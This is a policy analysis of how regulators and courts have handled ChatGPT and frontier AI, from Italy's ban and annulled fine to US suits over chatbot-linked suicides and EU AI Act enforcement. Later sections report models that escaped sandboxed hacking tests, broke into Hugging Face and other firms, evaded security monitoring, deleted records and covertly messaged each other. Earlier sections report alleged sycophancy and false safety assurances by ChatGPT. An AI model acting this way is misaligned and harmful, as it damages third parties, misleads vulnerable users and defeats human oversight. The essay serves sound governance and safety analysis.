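The Garante was fairly lenient about this. OpenAI had no dependable way to correct what a model says about someone. It said in November that it first tries further training and, if that fails, filters the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. The filter hides the mistake from users, but the model may still contain it. The age gate was also easy to get past, because a child could enter a false date of birth.

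Stronger age checks came only with Yoti, which OpenAI told the Garante about on 29 September. Yoti could scan an identity document, check a credit card in the user's name, or estimate the user's age from a selfie, with a stated error of 1.79 years. So Italians who wanted to use ChatGPT had to give another company a document, card details or a selfie, much as Scudiero had feared. But Yoti deleted the selfies immediately and told OpenAI only the result.

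The information campaign went worst. On 15 May *La Repubblica* ran an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and OpenAI bought advertising space in that paper and in *La Stampa*. Three days later, the Garante objected strongly that nobody had consulted it. OpenAI then proposed television and radio messages, which the Garante thought unlikely to reach enough people.

### The €15 million fine

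The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024. On 2 November it fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover for 2023. It announced the fine on 20 December (Garante Privacy, 2024). It also ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. According to Chiara, the Garante had never used this power before.

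Of the total, €9 million was for OpenAI's failures over its legal basis, privacy information and age checks. The Garante added €5.68 million because OpenAI had not carried out the 2023 campaign properly, and €320,000 because it had not reported the breach to Italy.

The Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis for training GPT models on people's data before launching ChatGPT, since its earliest draft assessment dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. The Garante did not rule that the training itself was unlawful. It left the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training, and whether ChatGPT's false statements about people broke the GDPR's accuracy rule, because it regarded both as continuing matters, which Ireland had by then become responsible for.

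These questions could have threatened the models themselves. OpenAI had told the Garante that more than 99 per cent of its initial training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and that it could not exclude personal information in advance. It would have been very hard for OpenAI to comply with a ruling that legitimate interest did not cover such data, but not with a ruling that it had done its paperwork late.

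OpenAI said in its defence that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023, had not expected ChatGPT to become a mass product, and had received no complaints between the launch and the order. It also argued that neither the GDPR nor Italian law required it to verify users' ages. The Garante answered that a company has to comply before it starts processing data, however successful its product becomes. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody minded, because people who do not know that a company has their data cannot complain about it.

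The size of the fine is easier to criticise. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) accepts that the violations were hard to contest, but notes that the sum was close to the €20 million imposed on Clearview AI, which has a reputation for mass biometric surveillance.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled it

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 21 March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, which it did in May, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The new information campaign was also on hold. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante had no power to issue it. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR or examine the other nine grounds.

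The ruling depends on the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule. If a company processes data across several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment takes the lead, so that the company deals with one regulator. A company with no EU establishment cannot use this rule, and each national authority can act against it in its own country. OpenAI had no EU establishment in March 2023, when the Garante issued its emergency order.

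OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, but the Irish authority did not recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had opened its formal proceedings. It argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by 15 February, and that only continuing ones had to go to the Irish authority. It based this on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national authorities coordinate. In that opinion, the Board describes changes of establishment as a problem "mainly" for continuing violations.

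ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) reports that the judge read "mainly" as not meaning "only", and held that under the same opinion every pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. She added that the Garante's reading would have required identifying the kind of violation before knowing which authority could decide the case. The Garante argued that the law in force at the time of a violation should apply, but she replied that only the facts about where OpenAI was established had changed, not the law. National authorities keep some power over urgent measures and purely local cases, but she found that neither exception applied. She also noted that other European authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. She split the legal costs between the parties because the questions were new.

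In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) identify a serious gap in the ruling. The judge explained how Italy lost its power over OpenAI's conduct at launch, but not how Ireland could have gained power over conduct that had ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. The clearest example is the unreported breach, which OpenAI had to report by 23 March 2023, a day before its Irish subsidiary legally existed. If Ireland cannot act on the failure to report it, no authority can. Christakis and Monga add that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company under investigation by about a dozen European authorities, could use the same reasoning to defeat all the pending cases by getting an EU establishment recognised shortly before the first fine.

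ADVANT Nctm is less concerned and expects the Irish authority to take up the questions the judge left open. This is plausible for OpenAI's ongoing practices, such as training on personal data, but it does not resolve the issue of a deadline that passed in 2023. In June, when PPC Land (2026) covered the critique, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

### BEUC's call and the other European investigations

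Also on 30 March 2023, the European consumer organisation BEUC called on EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots. It cited the CAIDP complaint and worried that consumers would wait years for the AI Act to protect them.

Investigations followed, though it is hard to credit BEUC with them. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the data protection authorities of Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened inquiries that spring, and the European Data Protection Board set up a ChatGPT taskforce in April. Some inquiries had a more obvious cause than BEUC's appeal. The French authority received at least five complaints, and the Polish one acted on a complaint from Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, about biographical details that ChatGPT made up. The taskforce published only "preliminary views" in May 2024. By March 2026, no authority except the Garante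 had published a final decision covering the months around ChatGPT's launch.

### What four weeks offline changed

Cross-Border Data Forum credits the temporary ban with a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age verification within weeks. That is a little too generous, since age verification took until the autumn and OpenAI said that users had been able to opt out since the launch. But OpenAI also admitted that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out until the Garante intervened. Extending the opt-out to them was a real gain for anyone whose name was on the web. OpenAI did so under the threat of staying shut out of Italy, long before the Garante imposed the fine that a court later annulled.

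None of the nine conditions concerned what the models could do. The Garante did not ask OpenAI to test GPT-4 for the dangers listed in its System Card or to show that the model was safe enough to sell. ChatGPT returned with better notices and forms, but without the independent assessment of the model that was CAIDP's central demand.

Data protection authorities have since interrupted training as well. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta went ahead nearly a year later, with clearer notices and better ways to object. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both cases concerned whose data the company was using, so either company could have trained an equally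 powerful model on other data in the meantime.

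## US investigations of harm to chatbot users

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They could name an injured consumer, which CAIDP had been unable to do in 2023, and they had a record of what the chatbot had written to their son. Within three weeks the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children, and over the following year state attorneys general opened their own investigations.

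### What the families allege

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) recounts many of the families' cases, relying on their court filings and press reports, so these accounts are second-hand allegations.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT helped Adam plan his death and drafted his suicide note. They also allege that when he considered leaving a sign so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then supplied a detailed plan for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury.

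The family of Joshua Enneking, an adult, alleges that ChatGPT promised to alert the authorities if he gave specific plans for an imminent suicide, and then did not. This resembles an ordinary deception claim, because ChatGPT allegedly told him of a safeguard that did not exist. Zane Shamblin, who was 23, repeatedly told ChatGPT that he was preparing to die, and it allegedly answered, "I'm not here to stop you". The parents of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, sued after he died from combining two substances that ChatGPT had allegedly called safe to take together.

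In some cases the alleged injury is a delusion. Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school, was discussing mathematics with ChatGPT when it told him he was close to a great discovery. It later told him that he had broken modern cryptography and should warn government agencies. During the episode, which lasted weeks, Brooks asked several times whether this was real, and ChatGPT assured him that it was. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent. In another case, ChatGPT allegedly supported Stein-Erik Soelberg's belief that his mother was poisoning him. He killed his mother, who had no control over what ChatGPT wrote to him, and then himself.

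Chat logs are good evidence of what a model wrote, but they can't show what the user would have done without it. Plaintiffs or reporters chose the published extracts, which don't indicate how often such conversations happen among hundreds of millions of users. Still, these cases come much closer to meeting the unfairness test in Section 5 of the FTC Act than anything in CAIDP's complaint did. Death is a substantial injury, and it would be hard to argue that a suicidal 16-year-old could reasonably have protected himself.

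The Raines' demands would allow OpenAI to keep offering ChatGPT. They asked for damages and for changes to the product, including age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods.

### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC issued its orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law. In 2023, CAIDP had quoted advice that Snap's chatbot, My AI, gave to a supposed 13-year-old. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had called for a market study of companion bots before the Raines filed their lawsuit, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025).

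A company that receives a 6(b) order must answer the agency's questions in a written report, in this case within 45 days, as PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* explained. The FTC wanted to know how the companies test for harm before and after deployment, how they enforce their age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations. It also asked how they make money from user engagement and how they develop and approve the characters that their chatbots play.

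The questions concern design and business models, which Senator Cruz had told the FTC in 2023 to leave alone. Yet the three commissioners voted unanimously to ask them, while the White House was pressing the agency to be less strict on AI. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called protecting children online "a top priority" and mentioned innovation in the same sentence.

The FTC cannot fine a company or change a product through a study. To do either, it would have to bring an enforcement case. In a statement that techyes reproduced, Commissioner Mark Meador wrote that the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if later inquiries showed that a company had broken the law. As of December 2026, the agency appears to have published no findings from the study.

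### The state attorneys general and sycophancy

In December 2025, dozens of state and territorial attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and ten other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The attorneys general asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safety tests before release, independent outside audits, and notices to users exposed to harmful outputs. The letter had no legal force, but the attorneys general can sue, and they warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking state law. Their requests for testing and outside audits resembled CAIDP's central demand.

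Sycophancy has a fairly well understood cause. Developers refine a model partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it made the model too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

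Florida claims that OpenAI deliberately built ChatGPT to agree with people because longer conversations produce more data and sell more subscriptions, according to the Miami Herald. Brooks's case gives this some support, because ChatGPT told him he needed a paid plan to develop his theory and he bought one at once. But one sale does not show what OpenAI's engineers intended, and the withdrawn update suggests that at least some of the flattery was a mistake. Florida may not need to prove intent, because it can seek penalties if a company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. After April 2025, OpenAI knew that its models could become sycophantic.

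Measuring sycophancy well enough to regulate it is harder. Uthmeier cited a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of sycophancy, because "yes" is the right answer to many ordinary requests. A useful test would have to include users who are wrong or unwell and record whether the model corrects them. It would also have to run long enough to catch problems that build up over weeks, as they did in Brooks's case.

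On 12 June 2026 OpenAI received a subpoena from a coalition of 42 attorneys general, led by Letitia James of New York. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, lists the subpoena's subjects as including sycophancy, advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, consumer and health data, and the treatment of minors and older people. The coalition also asked for OpenAI's internal policies. Five days before the subpoena, OpenAI had disclosed that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so the investigation could matter to investors long before any court saw the documents.

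Like the FTC's 2023 demand, the subpoena does not accuse OpenAI of anything. The company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

### Florida's criminal inquiry and lawsuit

Florida went further than the other states by opening a criminal inquiry into OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. Tom's Hardware dates the inquiry to April 2026, a year after the shooting. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, prosecutors had reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, the student whom Uthmeier identifies as the gunman. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told Ikner when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the attack, how to operate his gun.

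OpenAI says ChatGPT merely provided factual information and is not responsible for the shooting, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). That is a serious defence in a criminal case, where prosecutors ordinarily have to prove a guilty state of mind. A chat log of the student's questions and ChatGPT's replies doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI saw them. The inquiry was still open when Uthmeier filed his civil suit on 1 June.

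The widow of one victim is suing OpenAI separately in federal court. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that OpenAI has raised the First Amendment and that she argues its free speech protections cannot shield the company's conduct. If courts treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech, regulators will find it much harder to order changes to how it responds.

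Uthmeier's civil suit names Altman personally and several OpenAI companies. Its ten counts include deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The unfairness claims rest on the same three-part test as Section 5. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while knowing it was not, and that its advertisements left out the risk of false answers. He wants damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

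Florida's most specific allegations concern children's data. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies that know children under 13 are using their online services to get a parent's consent before collecting those children's personal information. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 use ChatGPT, that the free version has no age check, and that OpenAI begins collecting data before a user has made an account. If this is accurate, OpenAI was doing less to check ages in Florida in 2026 than it had agreed to do in Italy in 2023.

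Some of the other evidence is weaker than its prominence in the complaint suggests. Uthmeier describes a Stanford experiment in which a chatbot encouraged a supposed teenage girl who was hearing voices to take a trip into the woods, but he does not say that the chatbot was ChatGPT. CAIDP's evidence about My AI had the same problem. He also cites an MIT study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, though lonely people may use it more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests are more useful to him because they involved ChatGPT.

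Uthmeier's design claim also requires a safer way to build the product. Florida's main suggestion is that OpenAI could have built a chatbot "without the harm-causing features", which is too vague for an engineer to follow or a judge to enforce. Under the same claim, Uthmeier argues that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, and he includes human extinction among the dangers, citing OpenAI's own warnings. CAIDP had conceded that existential risk was outside the FTC's authority. Uthmeier made it part of a product liability case, but soon moved on to deaths and addiction.

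OpenAI first moved the case from Highlands County to a federal court in Fort Pierce, arguing that the references to COPPA raised a question of federal law. Florida answered that it was suing only under state law and asked the judge, Aileen Cannon, to send the case back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal court agreed in September that it had no jurisdiction. The dispute took most of the summer and did not resolve any of the claims about ChatGPT.

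### From changing ChatGPT to halting new models

Uthmeier's original complaint asked the court to end particular practices, such as collecting children's data without consent. On 28 September he went much further, filing a motion for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would also bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. In the motion, Uthmeier objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language and the way it prolongs conversations.

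His new evidence had little to do with children. He cited incidents including OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face and gaining access to an Australian government health site. He also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that most of the cases investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

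Uthmeier argued that OpenAI had in effect endorsed his request, because Altman had spoken in favour of slowing down and the company had just paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI can end a voluntary pause when it judges the safeguards adequate, whereas a court would make that judgement under an injunction. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with Florida on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". An order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to continue.

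The halt to development is also the request that fits the lawsuit least well. A Florida judge could order OpenAI to keep the state's minors off ChatGPT, which would mostly affect Florida. An order to halt development would in practice apply everywhere, because OpenAI does not develop separate models for each state. It would also leave the existing ChatGPT, the product in the families' cases, available to adults. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

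### Voluntary changes and court orders

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued and in the same month as the FTC's orders. The timing suggests that pressure helped, but no authority had required the controls. Florida complains that families have to choose to link a child's account to a parent's, and that even linked parents receive alerts only in "limited situations" and cannot see what their child has told ChatGPT. On that description, a teenager can avoid supervision by leaving the accounts unlinked. OpenAI also made its own decision to withdraw the GPT-4o update in April 2025, before the lawsuits.

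A court issued one order, which was very narrow. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had reinforced his delusions about her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account. The judge acted within days because the woman could identify a specific danger and a remedy that did not affect other users.

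Federal and state regulators have given present harms sustained attention since September 2025, with a study, a 42-member investigation, a criminal inquiry and a lawsuit. None of these is known to have led to an order requiring OpenAI to withdraw or change a model.

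## The EU AI Act and other laws written for frontier models

The FTC, the Garante and the state attorneys general all had to apply general laws, such as those on deceptive selling or personal data, to a technology those laws never mention. The EU's AI Act is among the first laws under which an authority can examine a general-purpose model itself and get it off the market. Its rules for the makers of these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had got into other organisations' computers.

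### The Commission's powers, step by step

The Act's heaviest duties for model makers apply to models with "systemic risk". The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks that are specific to highly capable models, can spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, rights or society. The company must test such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that helps them show compliance, but Meta has not, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

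Enforcement starts with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the Act, the European Commission can demand the documents a company has to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must say why it wants the information and set a deadline. Before making the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, a less formal conversation about the same matters.

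If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of outside experts. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" that a company comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it can fine a company that refuses. A request to reduce a systemic risk has to follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal does not mention an evaluation and requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". This is odd, because withdrawing a model usually costs a company far more than reducing a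 risk. Any company facing a withdrawal would surely argue that the Commission had to evaluate the model first.

A company can also end the matter by offering commitments during the structured dialogue, which the Commission can make binding.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules, gives false or incomplete information, refuses access to a model, or ignores a request under Article 93. It must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before it decides. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

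These powers are fairly close to what CAIDP wanted from the FTC in 2023, except that a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model. They also take longer to use than the Garante's, whose president stopped ChatGPT by signing a single order. But the Commission enforces these rules for the whole EU, so OpenAI could not defeat a fine by arguing that the case belonged to another country's regulator, as it did in Italy.

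The AI Office is small for this work. Soares reports that it had 145 staff when the powers began, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. SaferAI was one of several groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early.

### Models that left their tests

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack.

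OpenAI had been testing how good its models were at hacking. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that the company had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and put the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. A month later, OpenAI published a technical report on the breach and acknowledged that it had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments (summarised in Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

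OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. In the case with the most serious impact, a Claude model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

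### The Commission's inquiry

The Commission used its new powers within about five weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that by early September the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had confirmed that it was asking some developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the developers. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as companies under investigation over the break-ins.

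*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. On security, it asked whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. In a speech quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen promised to "take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act.

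On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The case was therefore still at the Article 91 stage, with no public sign of an evaluation under Article 92 or a request to restrict or withdraw any model.

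An alert from the scientific panel could also lead to an evaluation. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission. If the case leads to a fine, OpenAI's technical report will matter, because a company that overlooked repeated warnings is easier to call negligent. The report puts OpenAI in much the same position as its System Card did in 2023, when CAIDP used the company's own disclosures against it.

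### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The obvious defence for both companies is that the break-ins all happened during tests. Under Article 2(8), in the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service.

Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin only when a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, given in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, also excludes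 models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If the main model in the breach fits that exclusion, Article 55 never applied to it.

In the copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, Recital 25, part of the explanatory preamble, extends the exemption to "product-oriented research, testing and development". It would therefore not help the Commission to argue that the companies were developing products rather than doing science.

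People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could nonetheless count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The best textual support for this is the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* covers risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would be pointless if nothing before release could count.

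Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that the Act applies once a company deploys a system, even if only its own staff use it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this some support. It describes an exception for models used for purely internal processes, but the exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Apollo also thinks, however, that the Act doesn't cover work before any deployment. The argument would therefore work against OpenAI only if the company was already using the unreleased model for its ordinary business, which a hacking test doesn't establish.

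Article 2(8) also has an exception of its own, for "testing in real world conditions". The models did act in the real world, but it would be a stretch to call this real-world testing, since both companies were trying to run closed tests and failed to keep them closed.

The companies seem to have the stronger argument when a model never reached a customer, but the Commission's case improves if the model went on sale. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved and described only the other as "pre-release", while Anthropic's incidents included versions of Claude that it also sells. Article 2(8) does not obviously apply to a model that was already on the market when the test took place. Even if the model was released later, the Commission could ask whether the company considered the break-in when it assessed the model's risks, without having to show that the test itself broke the law.

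Under the companies' reading, a developer could avoid the rules written for the most capable models by keeping its most capable model in-house. The Commission's reading also has a practical limit, because the Commission could ask a company to contain its tests better but cannot withdraw an unreleased model from the market.

OpenAI has not relied on the exemption in every case. It filed an incident report with the Commission about a separate case in the spring, when its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send one another messages. A Commission spokesperson warned that such reports are "not just a tick-box" exercise but would not say when this one arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Filing a report is a sensible precaution when a company's duties are unclear, so it does not amount to an admission that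 the Act applied.

### Complaints under California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It relies heavily on companies' own promises. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The developer also may not make false or misleading statements about those risks.

This makes a new kind of complaint possible. CAIDP had to use non-binding FTC guidance to argue that GPT-4 failed a general test of unfairness. A critic in California can compare what a company did before a release with its framework, and ask the state attorney general to act on any mismatch. The critic needs no evidence that anyone was hurt. But companies write these frameworks themselves, so a cautious legal department will prefer vague commitments that are hard to break.

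As with the FTC, a complainant cannot force the authority to act. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Whistleblowers can sue over violations of their protections, but they can win only an injunction and legal fees. SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 93, so a successful complaint would lead to a financial penalty but would not take the model off the market.

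Companies must also report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and members of the public can report one too. But according to the California Legislature's summary, the bill exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders may never see the best evidence for a complaint.

It is doubtful that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena go through the four types of incident that the law covers. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The other requires no injury, but the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It must also have done so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially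 increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so KQED went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The two were less sure about deception itself, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, though they put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web. Arnold and Llerena expected the last condition to be the hardest to satisfy, because the breach caused limited financial harm and was far from causing mass casualties.

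They argue that the law requires conclusions too early. A company has to file a report only once it knows that its model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has risen, but the report is meant to help officials find those things out. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, so they have the same gap. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong but did not think the work was finished.

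Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep a technical way to slow or stop them, and would let federal officials step in during an emergency, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). A power to shut down a system could apply to a model that its developer had never released, which Article 93 does not cover.

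### A present harm with a predicted cause

Hugging Face had to fight off an intrusion, and another company lost records. These are present harms, but researchers had discussed their cause for years as a future danger. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED about working there on what would happen once models could cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on. Soares reported that experts saw two long-identified risks in the breach: loss of control and the use of models for cyberattacks.

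Laws that classify incidents by the harm done deal badly with an incident that is both a present harm and a warning about future models. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model, on that ground alone, only if someone is killed or injured. The break-ins were therefore too small to count as a catastrophe under the law, although they were an early example of behaviour that could lead to one. The AI Act handles such incidents better because its definition of systemic risk covers both actual and foreseeable effects, so the Commission can treat a break-in both as damage already done and as a warning about the next model.

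In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mostly with the people who had left the test connected to the internet. In September, after studying the same events more closely, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Someone who had read only the July account could reasonably have classified the case as careless security, a familiar present harm.

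The incidents are still weak evidence for the most extreme fears. Anthropic found that its models never pursued a goal beyond their assigned exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide their actions. One model stopped when it identified its target as real, although it continued in most reruns from points in that transcript. Hugging Face detected and stopped OpenAI's models by itself, and Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent by OpenAI.

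Researchers can now measure a behaviour once debated only in the abstract. Anthropic simulated the conditions of one incident and tested several models in them. Claude Mythos 5, which it had judged to behave worst, was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to real systems.

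## Proposals to pause: what would stop, for how long and on what condition

In early 2023, almost all the pressure to limit how fast AI companies could build new models came from outside those companies. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for such limits too. The pauses and slowdowns proposed between those dates would stop quite different things, and several leave out who would order them or what would end them.

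### Two models from 2023

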